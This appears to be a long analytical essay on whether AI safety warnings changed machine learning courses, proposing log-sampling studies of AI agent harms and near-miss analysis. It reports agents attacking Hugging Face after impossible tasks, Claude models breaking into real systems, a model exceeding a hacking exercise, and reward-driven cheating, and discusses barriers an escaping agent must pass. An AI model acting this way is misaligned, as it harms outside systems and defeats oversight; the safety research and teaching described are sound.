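These figures describe a single month, so they show no trend. Many of the majors are probably too new to have changed since 2023. The software found 62 in January 2026 and 73 in April, and Muzny and colleagues cite an earlier count, based on graduation records, of only 19 American universities offering bachelor's degrees in AI in 2023. The figures also miss many students, because 56% of the institutions had no AI program, and students there may still learn machine learning as part of an ordinary computer science degree.

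An ethics requirement is also different from safety content in a machine learning course. Muzny and colleagues classified courses by type and did not study what instructors teach in them. They had a category for responsible or ethical AI but none for safety. Georgia Tech's *CS 6603 AI Ethics* (2026), for example, is about techniques for reducing bias. A student could pass such a course without learning why an agent that developers reward for passing tests may start to cheat, just as a medical student could pass an ethics course without learning how to prevent drug mix-ups. Adding an ethics requirement may also leave existing machine learning courses unchanged.

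### What the computing societies recommend

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society publish voluntary guidelines for undergraduate computer science degrees about once a decade. They wrote the latest edition, CS2023, with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Eaton and Epstein, two members of the committee for the AI section, write in *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum* that universities and colleges around the world use the guidelines, but Muzny and colleagues could not find documentation of any university applying them to its curriculum as a whole.

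CS2023 sets aside 270 teaching hours for topics every graduate should know, including 12 hours for AI. The 2013 edition had none. Three of the 12 hours, or about 1% of the 270, are for "Applications and Societal Impact". In that time a lecturer is supposed to cover at least one application of AI, the uses and shortcomings of image generators and language models, and an overview of ethics, fairness, trust, privacy, human oversight and sustainability.

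The machine learning unit adds bias and "unintended consequences", according to ACM's online text (2025). Neither unit lists safety or alignment as a topic. The closest items are human oversight, the failure modes of generative models, and an optional topic called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from how they behave. The committee recommends teaching ethics alongside the methods it applies to rather than in a separate session.

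ACM's *Principles and Processes* (2024) gives the dates of the drafts, which overlap with the 2023 warnings:

| Date | Work on CS2023 | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Surveys of educators and industry | |
| May 2022 | First draft | |
| November 2022 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | Second draft | Pause letter |
| May 2023 | | Extinction statement |
| August 2023 | Third draft | |
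| October 2023 | Committee asks AI specialists for comments | |
| January 2024 | Final text | |

The guidelines included concern about the effects of AI before either warning could have influenced them. ACM's *AI Version Beta* (2023), the March 2023 draft, told developers to consider AI's "significant societal impacts". According to ACM's *Version Alpha Revision Report* (2023), the committee added inverse reinforcement learning because a reviewer of the 2022 draft suggested it. The committee turned down a request to add cooperation between AI systems to its introductory unit.

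The comments of October 2023 are a better test, because reviewers had by then had months to read both warnings. ACM's *Gamma Version Revision Report* (2023) lists the main ones. One reviewer wanted more emphasis on ethics and another wanted more on how generative models work, and the committee responded by raising the time for applications and societal impact from two hours to three. A third pointed out that none of the 16 learning outcomes for machine learning mentioned ethics, so the committee added one that did. The harshest critic called the draft archaic and said a student who followed it could not get a job in AI.

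Nobody mentions extinction, the pause letter or the extinction statement in this log, in the log for the 2022 draft, or in ACM's *Version Beta Revision Report* (2023), which covers the draft of March 2023. The logs leave out minor comments, so a passing reference could have gone unrecorded. But if either text had been an important reason for the extra hour, someone would probably have mentioned it.

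### University courses on AI safety

Courses devoted to AI safety were rare before 2023. In *About This Course*, the instructor of a winter 2024 graduate course on alignment reported knowing of only four earlier regular courses on the subject at major universities, three of which had started within the previous six months. This is one person's count, but it suggests a rise in new courses in the second half of 2023, just after the two warnings and less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

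The instructor's own reasons were that general-purpose systems bring risks in areas their designers never thought to check, such as biotechnology, and that these systems may soon be able to pursue goals without supervision. The first half of the course covered mathematical models of very powerful AI, and the second covered methods for making language models safer.

Published materials from several other courses show what they teach and why. *Beyond Prompting* (Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week elective, taught at a Japanese engineering university in 2024, that took 35 students from the basics of machine learning to planning a safety evaluation. Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025) was an advanced seminar in which students debated research papers. Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) was a graduate course that required earlier study of machine learning. Stanford taught CS120 in autumn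 2024 and again in 2025 (Stanford, 2024, 2025).

| Course | Term | Students | Use of the four candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment course in *About This Course* | Winter 2024 | Graduate | None in the instructor's reasons |
| Phan and colleagues | 2024 | Mostly graduate, elective | None in the reasons for the course |
| Princeton | Spring 2025 | Advanced seminar | None in the readings from January to April 9 |
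| Harvard | Autumn 2025 | Mostly graduate, by application | None among the listed readings |
| Stanford | Autumn 2024 and 2025 | Undergraduate | A session on AI and mental health, with no reason given |

None of these courses appears to be required for a degree. More courses have followed at other universities, including UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025), a course at IIT Kharagpur (2026), the University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) for master's students, and UMass Amherst's *Computer Science 690S* (2026).

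The strongest hint that an incident influenced teaching is the Stanford session on mental health. Two guests from OpenAI gave it on October 21, 2025, about two months after the Raine family sued the company. Harvard scheduled a session on emotional reliance and persuasion for that November. The timing is consistent with the lawsuit having influenced the courses, but OpenAI was also working with clinicians on the same problem that autumn, so it had another reason to send speakers. The lawsuit does not appear on either university's schedule.

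Otherwise the instructors relied mainly on technical research. Harvard and Princeton both list *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which describes the experiment with the misplaced coin. The International AI Safety Report summarizes that experiment, but a lecturer has little reason to assign the summary when students can read the original. Harvard also planned an experiment for October 23, 2025 to show how impossible tasks can lead AI systems to lie or scheme. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face nine months later, after OpenAI gave them impossible tasks, so a researcher who knew the literature could teach the hazard before the incident made it famous.

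Boaz Barak, who taught the Harvard course, introduced it with warnings of catastrophe. His *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) sets out predictions for the next decade that range from utopia to human extinction, and its appendix includes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 30 years. Barak presented these predictions to show how much people disagree. He promised that the course itself would focus on measurement, quoting the saying "you can't improve what you don't measure", and he listed aviation among the fields that might offer lessons. He does not mention *To Err Is Human*, which had also looked to aviation.

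### The standard machine learning course

There appears to be no survey of how many standard machine learning courses or textbooks include a unit on safety. Muzny and colleagues leave the content of individual courses to later research. Some instructors have added related material. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) cites an earlier project that put responsible AI modules into machine learning classes, but this doesn't show how common such modules are.

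Barak expected students in his Harvard course to know the content of an undergraduate machine learning course, such as gradient descent, neural networks and linear regression. He listed no safety topics. This is only weak evidence that undergraduate courses leave out safety, because instructors list only what students need in order to follow the lectures.

*Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (2026) asks the more useful question of whether courses connect harms to the technical mechanisms behind them. A lecture on wrongful arrests would do little to meet this standard unless students also learned how a facial recognition system produces a false match. The project has collected materials from 16 courses but examined only some of them closely, so it cannot yet show what is typical.

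Departments can add courses quickly when new tools change what programmers do. *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (2026) found 18 courses on AI-assisted software engineering with public lists of topics. Many of the courses cover prompting and the use of coding agents, and several include AI ethics. But they teach students to build software with AI, and most of their students will not train a model.

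Adding safety to a standard course is harder than starting an elective. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) reports that only 34% of the departments that answered a survey offered more than two undergraduate AI courses in 2023–24, so most had few places to put new material. The Harvard format would also be difficult to transfer, because it depended on motivated students who cared little about grades and on a great deal of staff time. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, doubts that the course would have gone as well with undergraduates.

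### What else could explain the new courses?

All the dated safety courses above came after the 2023 warnings, but they also came after ChatGPT, the explanation instructors give most often. The description of Singapore Management University's undergraduate course *AI Safety* begins with "the advancement of systems like GPT". Phan and colleagues refer to the spread of generative AI into everyday work and to students who use chatbots long before they hear of AI safety. The instructor of the winter 2024 course described chatbots as an early form of the general AI that made the subject urgent.

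Student demand probably helped too. At Harvard, 274 people filled out an interest form for a class that ended up with about 69 students. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group with no work assigned outside its weekly meetings. The warnings may still be a cause, because students may have become interested after reading about the pause letter or the extinction statement.

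Funders paid for some of the teaching. Open Philanthropy's *Course Development Grants* describes a program for academics who want to create courses on several subjects, listing AI alignment first. A typical grant for a mid-career academic is $30,000 to $50,000, and the foundation would like each course to run at least three times. Open Philanthropy's *University of Utah — Course on Human-AI Alignment* (2023) records an award of $31,773 in August 2023. This was five months after the pause letter, but the foundation does not mention the letter, and the program's stated purpose is to reduce global catastrophic risks.

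Employers want more AI skills, though not necessarily safety skills. *Bridging the Skills Gap* (2025) reports that 12.3% of job postings in computing and mathematics listed at least one AI skill in 2024, up from 1.6% in 2010. AI companies influence safety courses more directly because they supply some of the teachers. Barak works part-time on OpenAI's alignment team and acknowledges this potential conflict of interest in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*. He invited speakers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and independent groups, but found OpenAI speakers easier to get.

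The ethics requirements may have older causes. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) cites calls from 2017 and 2018 to teach the social effects of AI in technical courses. Some of the 25 majors that require an ethics course would probably require one even if neither warning had appeared.

ChatGPT is the best-supported of these explanations, since several instructors cite it or similar systems as a reason. The warnings could also have had an indirect effect, for example by making a department more willing to approve a course that someone already wanted to teach, but there is no good evidence for or against this.

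### A study that could settle the question

No published study appears to have asked what caused machine learning courses to change. Medicine at least had repeated surveys of course directors.

A good study would follow the main machine learning course at a random sample of departments. Researchers would collect each course's syllabus for every year from about 2018, and lecture slides where possible. People who did not know the year would then judge whether each version covered safety, whether it explained the technical cause of a harm, and whether it cited any of the four candidates. Choosing only courses now known for teaching safety would exaggerate the change.

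Dates alone could not separate the effects of the two warnings from the effect of ChatGPT, so the researchers would have to ask instructors why they made each change. They would have to start with an open question and offer a list of possible reasons only later, since people may credit a famous letter once someone reminds them of it. A citation would not prove influence either, because a lecturer who had already planned a unit on safety might show the extinction statement on the first slide to get students' attention.

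Old syllabi are hard to get. Andrews and colleagues gathered only 24, from 16 American institutions, because many universities restrict access and few people responded to requests. Muzny and colleagues plan to run their software about once a semester. This should show how degree requirements change from 2026 onward, but it cannot show what lecturers taught in 2022.

The effect of the Hugging Face intrusion should be easier to isolate, because the intrusion came more than three years after the two warnings. The autumn 2026 syllabi are the first that could reflect it, so researchers could still interview instructors about any changes while they remember their reasons.

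## What would a document need in order to change machine learning courses?

None of the four candidates has clearly changed a standard machine learning course. A document would have a better chance if it counted the harm from one well-defined use of AI and traced the cases to engineers' practices, which would give lecturers something specific to teach. Much of the method could come from the hospital studies. The data would be harder to get because AI companies hold nearly all of it. The bodies that could act on the results also have much less power over universities than their counterparts in medicine do.

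### A count for one use of AI

AI agents that can change real files, accounts or databases are a good use to start with. Each task has a beginning, an end and a log of what the agent did, much like a hospital admission and its record. Harm from chatbots may worry the public more, but much of it happens after the conversation ends and is never logged.

The formula behind the 98,000 deaths needs only small changes:

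preventable serious harms = tasks × share in which the agent did harm × share of harms that were serious × share of serious harms judged preventable

All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Step | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Tasks on live systems in a year | 200 million |
| Tasks in the random sample | 30,000 |
| Sampled tasks with a warning sign in the log | 3,000 |
| Tasks in which the agent did harm | 120 (0.4% of the sample) |
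| Harms that were serious | 30 (25% of harms) |
| Serious harms judged preventable | 18 (60% of serious harms) |
| Estimated preventable serious harms in a year | 120,000 |

Researchers would draw the sample at random from the logs of every participating company. Software would search each log for warning signs from a published list, such as deleted data, a restored backup, a security alert or the use of a password that the task did not require. Two engineers with no ties to the companies would then read each flagged log separately, contact the affected customer if necessary, and decide whether anyone suffered a loss, whether the agent caused it, and whether a known good practice would have prevented it. Before starting, they would need to define serious harm, for example as a loss of more than $10,000 or a failure that stopped a service for a day. At an hour per log, the two readings would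 take 6,000 hours, or three to four years of one person's work.

The reviewers would judge separately whether the serious harms were preventable, because the Institute of Medicine only assumed that fatal injuries were as preventable as other injuries.

Each of the 18 cases represents about 6,700 harms, so chance strongly affects the estimate. Even if the reviewers made no mistakes, the 95% range would be about 71,000 to 190,000 harms.

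Language models could help flag logs, but people should decide what counts as a harm. The AI reviewers in the Hugging Face investigation repeatedly left out evidence and were too confident, according to *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026).

The choice of denominator can change the result even more than the reviewers do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Three came from a search of about 141,000 logs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. A fourth was in logs that this search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million logs of many kinds and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, which makes the models look about 2,600 times safer. Most of the added logs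 probably came from tasks in which the agent had no live system to damage, so they don't belong in the denominator.

The British AI Security Institute got a very different figure when it deliberately gave another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, internet access during a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 10% to 36%. The model was running without its usual safeguards, so the figure does not apply to ordinary customers.

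### When reviewers disagree

Suppose that the flagged logs really do contain 18 preventable serious harms. Each reviewer recognizes 70% of them, but also wrongly finds such a harm in 1% of the other 2,982 logs. If the two reviewers make their mistakes independently, the estimate depends heavily on the rule for combining their answers:

| Rule for counting a case | Cases in the sample | Estimated yearly total |
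|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewers | 18 | 120,000 |
| One reviewer's judgment is enough, and only one reads each log | 42 | 283,000 |
| Two reviewers must both say yes | 9 | 61,000 |
| Either of two reviewers may say yes | 76 | 505,000 |

The highest total from the same logs is more than eight times the lowest. Harmless logs are so common that even a 1% error rate produces more false alarms than there are real cases.

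The two reviewers would agree on 97.8% of the logs, but in nearly all of those logs neither saw a problem. Of the 76 logs that at least one of them counted, they would agree on only 9. Cohen's kappa is a better measure. It is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Here it is 0.20, about as poor as the reliability of 0.23 for single reviews of hospital deaths. The document should therefore report kappa as well as the percentage, and show the total under each rule.

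Researchers could also correct the total. They would mix in logs for which they already knew the answer, measure how often each reviewer was wrong, and apply this formula:

true share = (share counted − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of real cases recognized − false alarm rate)

A single reviewer counts 1.414% of the flagged logs. Subtracting the false alarm rate of 1% and dividing by 69% gives 0.6%, or 18 logs, which is correct. But if the researchers had mismeasured the false alarm rate as 1.2%, the corrected total would be 62,000 instead of 120,000. They would need thousands of logs whose correct classification is already known to measure that rate accurately enough.

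### Harms that have not happened yet

Another gap in the design is that the warning signs may miss some harms. Researchers could check by reading 1,000 of the 27,000 logs without a warning sign, but finding no harms in that sample would not rule out harms in the other 26,000.

If harms occur at a rate p, the chance of finding none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so if n cases contain no harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. If 1,000 logs contain no harm, the bound is 0.3%, or 81 of 27,000 logs. That is more than four times the 18 cases that the reviewers were supposed to find, so the researchers would have to read many more logs.

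The same bound shows why counting cannot rule out a catastrophe. If none of the 200 million tasks in a year caused one, the true rate could still be as high as three a year. Lowering the bound to one a century would take 300 years without a catastrophe, and the bound would apply to future agents only if they were like the ones counted.

The cases would also have to be independent, which they may not be. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could exchange messages, so one cause affected hundreds of tasks at once.

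### Learning from near misses

Nuclear regulators have a similar problem. Severe damage to a reactor's core, which can release large amounts of radiation, is so rare that regulators can learn little about the risk by counting cases. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore studies "precursors", events that would have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC started doing this in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, mainly to estimate the risk from all American plants together.

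NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains the procedure. Operators must report certain events, and NRC staff screen every report. For possible precursors, analysts use a computer model of the plant to calculate the probability of core damage, given what had already failed. They generally call an event a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, though the threshold is higher for some events. If the probability is at least one in a thousand, they call the event a significant precursor.

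In a simplified example with invented numbers, a plant loses its outside power supply. The core will be damaged only if both backup generators fail (a 1 in 100 chance each) and staff then fail to restore power in time (a 1 in 10 chance). The probability of core damage is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in 100,000, so the event is a precursor. If one generator had already been out of service, the probability would have been one in 1,000, and the same power cut would have been a significant precursor. No one was hurt in either case, but the calculation shows that the missing generator made core damage 100 times more likely.

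Such events are common enough to study. The NRC listed 138 precursors in a review of one decade. The last significant one had occurred in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Analysts can also use the probabilities to estimate how often core damage should occur, as *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* does for 1990 to 1993.

Loss-of-control incidents could serve the same purpose up to a point. An agent that escapes from a test also has to get past several barriers, such as isolation from the internet, automatic alerts, staff who respond to them, the defenses of outside systems, and a shutdown mechanism. For each incident, investigators could record which barriers failed and which one stopped the agent. At Hugging Face, isolation failed, and staff who saw early alerts let the test go on.

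Turning this into a probability would be much harder than for a reactor, because engineers know roughly how often generators fail, but few comparable figures exist for AI safeguards. One is the British result that a particular model with internet access exceeded its task in 9 of 43 runs. That figure could be out of date as soon as a new model appears.

A more basic problem is that the barriers are not independent. Unlike a failed generator, an agent that gets past one safeguard may use the same skill on the next. Multiplying the failure rates could therefore make a catastrophe look far less likely than it is. The catastrophe also has no agreed description, unlike core damage.

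For now, ranking incidents would be more honest than calculating probabilities. In a June 2026 progress report, METR charted incidents by how far the agent knowingly went beyond its instructions and how deceptive it was. The number of safeguards still in place would be a useful third measure, because it would let a lecturer pick out the cases in which only one was left.

### Access to the logs

The New York researchers could read 30,000 records because hospitals gave them access. AI companies have reasons to refuse such access. Their logs contain customers' private data and trade secrets, and some of the companies' records may embarrass them.

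METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much access matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It supported this with eight claims, such as that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, rather than with a count of harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do more damage. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

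Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report but did not examine the data behind it. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to block or redact their review, but it made no redactions.

METR got better terms for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It saw extensive private data and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important to its conclusions. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold in July. Akinai (2026) reports in the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that Anthropic went further in October, when it began giving six METR staff nearly the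 same access as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to the report.

This is probably enough access for the proposed study, but it depends on one company's goodwill. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke it at any time. A regulator would not have that problem, and new laws do require some reporting:

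- **European Union.** Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents under the AI Act. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports.
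- **California.** Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts these reports from public records requests. From January 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary without names.
- **New York.** The deadline is 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger, according to the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027. Reports will again be confidential, and the first yearly summary is due in 2028.

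Illinois has also passed a law on the most advanced models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

None of this is a count like the one in New York's hospitals. California's law covers four kinds of incident, and three of them require that someone was harmed. A loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so lawyers would have to argue about whether it fits that description. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes events that could have caused harm, which a study of near misses would need.

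The state laws also do not require companies to report how many tasks their agents carried out, so the reports can't be used to calculate an incident rate per task. A report must include little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. CSET, a research center at Georgetown, has proposed a more detailed standard template, which would make incidents easier to compare.

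A better law for this purpose would give approved researchers a random sample of logs each year, with customers' names removed, and let them publish without the company's consent. Companies could still ask to remove secrets. California already has a suitable rule for published safety documents. A developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

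### An author both sides can trust

AI researchers who fear human extinction and those who worry more about present harms often distrust each other's work, and many in both groups distrust the AI companies. The Institute of Medicine's committee, which combined doctors with outsiders, is a useful model for choosing who writes the document.

The National Academies, which include the Institute's successor, the National Academy of Medicine, could appoint a comparable committee for AI. The committee should include researchers from both camps, lecturers who teach the standard machine learning course, and safety engineers from other industries. Employees of AI companies could explain the logs but should not judge them.

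METR has the technical knowledge for the work and has shown that it will criticize a company even when they agree. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and accepted its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR has also worked with rivals Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time, in the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

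Gyges thinks METR is too close to the companies, and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work there. An auditor with such ties to a client would normally have to step aside. These ties are a good reason not to make METR the only author, though they don't show that its findings are wrong.

The committee could also give the same logs to a reviewer from each camp and publish both sets of answers. If the totals were close, neither camp could easily dismiss them. If they were far apart, readers would at least see which cases caused the difference.

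### From cases to lessons

A total by itself would give lecturers little more than the 5% probability of extinction did. Reviewers would have to record which engineering practice had failed in each preventable case, in terms that a student could recognize. Four practices already belong in a machine learning course:

| Practice | How it can fail | What students could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Data splits | Scans of the same patient are in both the training and the test data, so the score is too high | Split the data by patient and search for duplicates |
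| Evaluation | A test includes impossible tasks or an internet connection nobody intended | Confirm that every task has a solution, and try to reach the internet before starting |
| Reward design | An agent gains by passing a test but not by admitting that it can't | Give credit for reporting a broken task or stopping safely |
| Monitoring | Staff see a warning, but no rule tells them to act on it | Decide in advance which warnings stop a run, and practice stopping one |

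Companies' own explanations often need more detail before anyone can teach them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes its incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. "Operational security" is too vague for an exercise. The account of the four break-ins is more useful because it explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Students could reproduce that mistake safely and learn to check for it.

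The sample would also show which remedies matter most. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in 9 of the 18 preventable cases the agent had permission to delete data but didn't need it for its task. Removing such permissions might prevent about 60,000 serious harms a year. That would be a strong reason to spend an hour of a course on permissions, and companies could make the change immediately.

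The document would also need a target that someone can measure, unlike the one in *To Err Is Human*. The committee could repeat the same study every year and set the target as a rate per million tasks, since the number of tasks will probably grow. The sample would have to be larger than in the example, because a fall from 18 cases to 9 could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need about 80,000 tasks a year, and about 47 cases in the first year, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rate that had halved. Repeating the study would also keep the examples current.

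The document would need a second target for teaching, such as having half of all standard machine learning courses cover the four practices within five years. The committee would first have to survey what those courses teach now.

Each recommendation would then need a named recipient:

- The computing societies behind CS2023 could publish a short supplement on the four practices, without waiting about a decade for the next edition.
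- ABET, which accredits computing degrees, could add them to its criteria.
- Conference organizers could ask authors how they separated their data and contained their agents.
- AI companies could test job applicants on the practices and release cases for teaching.
- Legislators could require access to the logs, including the number of tasks.
- Lecturers could receive a set of exercises and data that fit into two or three existing classes.

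### What medicine can require and computing cannot

These recipients have less authority than those in medicine:

| | Medicine in the United States | Machine learning in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation of degrees | Schools need it for their students to qualify as doctors | Optional, through ABET |
| License to practice | Required in every state | None |
| Examination | National licensing exams, which cover patient safety | None |
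| Curriculum guidelines | Accreditors can enforce their own standards | CS2023, which is voluntary |
| After graduation | Residency programs must meet an accreditor's rules | Employers and conferences set their own |

ABET is the closest thing computing has to a medical accreditor. Its criteria already require computing students to learn about secure computing and about computing's effects on society, so it could add AI safety without a new kind of rule. But many leading computer science departments lack its accreditation and would lose little by ignoring its requirements.

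A license for machine learning engineers seems unlikely. The council that runs American engineering licensing exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few employers asked for the qualification, and engineers could work without it.

Conferences have more influence over researchers, because careers depend on publishing there. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the wider effects of their work, and a year later it replaced this requirement with a checklist. Doctoral students learn what such a checklist requires, even if no course covers it. But most undergraduates never submit a paper, and an author can fill in a checklist without changing the research.

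Employers probably have the most influence on undergraduate courses. If large AI companies asked every applicant how to test whether an agent's environment was really isolated, students would want to learn how, and departments would notice. Companies could start asking within one hiring season, but they could stop just as quickly, and they might avoid questions that reflect badly on their own methods.

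Safety teaching spread slowly through medical schools, even though accrediting bodies can insist on changes to what schools teach. Those bodies still have to use that power, and schools still need people who can teach the subject.

### Objections

People who think AI could cause human extinction may object that any count would draw attention to present harms and away from larger future ones. A lecturer with an estimate of 120,000 damaged files and accounts, and no estimate for a catastrophe, might conclude that only the damage to files and accounts is a real problem.

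The objection is right that a count cannot show how much effort to devote to a catastrophe, and the 3/n bound shows why more counting would not help. The document should say so clearly and give near misses their own chapter, but leave their uncertain probabilities out of the total. However, the two kinds of harm overlap more in teaching than in politics. An agent that cheats on a programming exercise and the agents that attacked Hugging Face both responded to rewards for passing a test, so learning to design better rewards is relevant to both problems.

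Machine learning has no licensing, and no document can compel universities to change their courses. The Institute of Medicine could not compel anyone either, but its report gave bodies with some power a reason to act. AI companies could set up an institute to accredit training for staff who run agents, as nuclear companies did for their plants, and universities might then adapt their courses to match.

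Courts and customers could also apply pressure. A respected list of good practices would make it easier to argue, as California does against OpenAI, that a company should have foreseen the harm. Hospitals or banks that buy AI agents could demand that suppliers follow the list. These pressures would reach universities indirectly, if at all, so the target of half of all courses in five years may be too optimistic.

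The hardest objection to answer is that teaching may change because tools and jobs change, without any document. ChatGPT and coding agents already seem to have prompted new courses. If most graduates soon supervise agents at work, lecturers will have to teach supervision. Toolmakers may also build in the safeguards, for example by preventing agents from deleting data unless a person approves, and students would then have less to learn.

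Tools and jobs could well have more influence than any report, but they mainly reward students for getting agents to work. A fault that damages someone else's system may never affect the person who ran the agent. Companies also need evidence to decide which safeguards to turn on by default. The best time to publish a document may be while departments are rewriting their courses. A lecturer who is already planning a class on agents could use a few well-documented cases and an exercise without waiting for an accreditor to require them.
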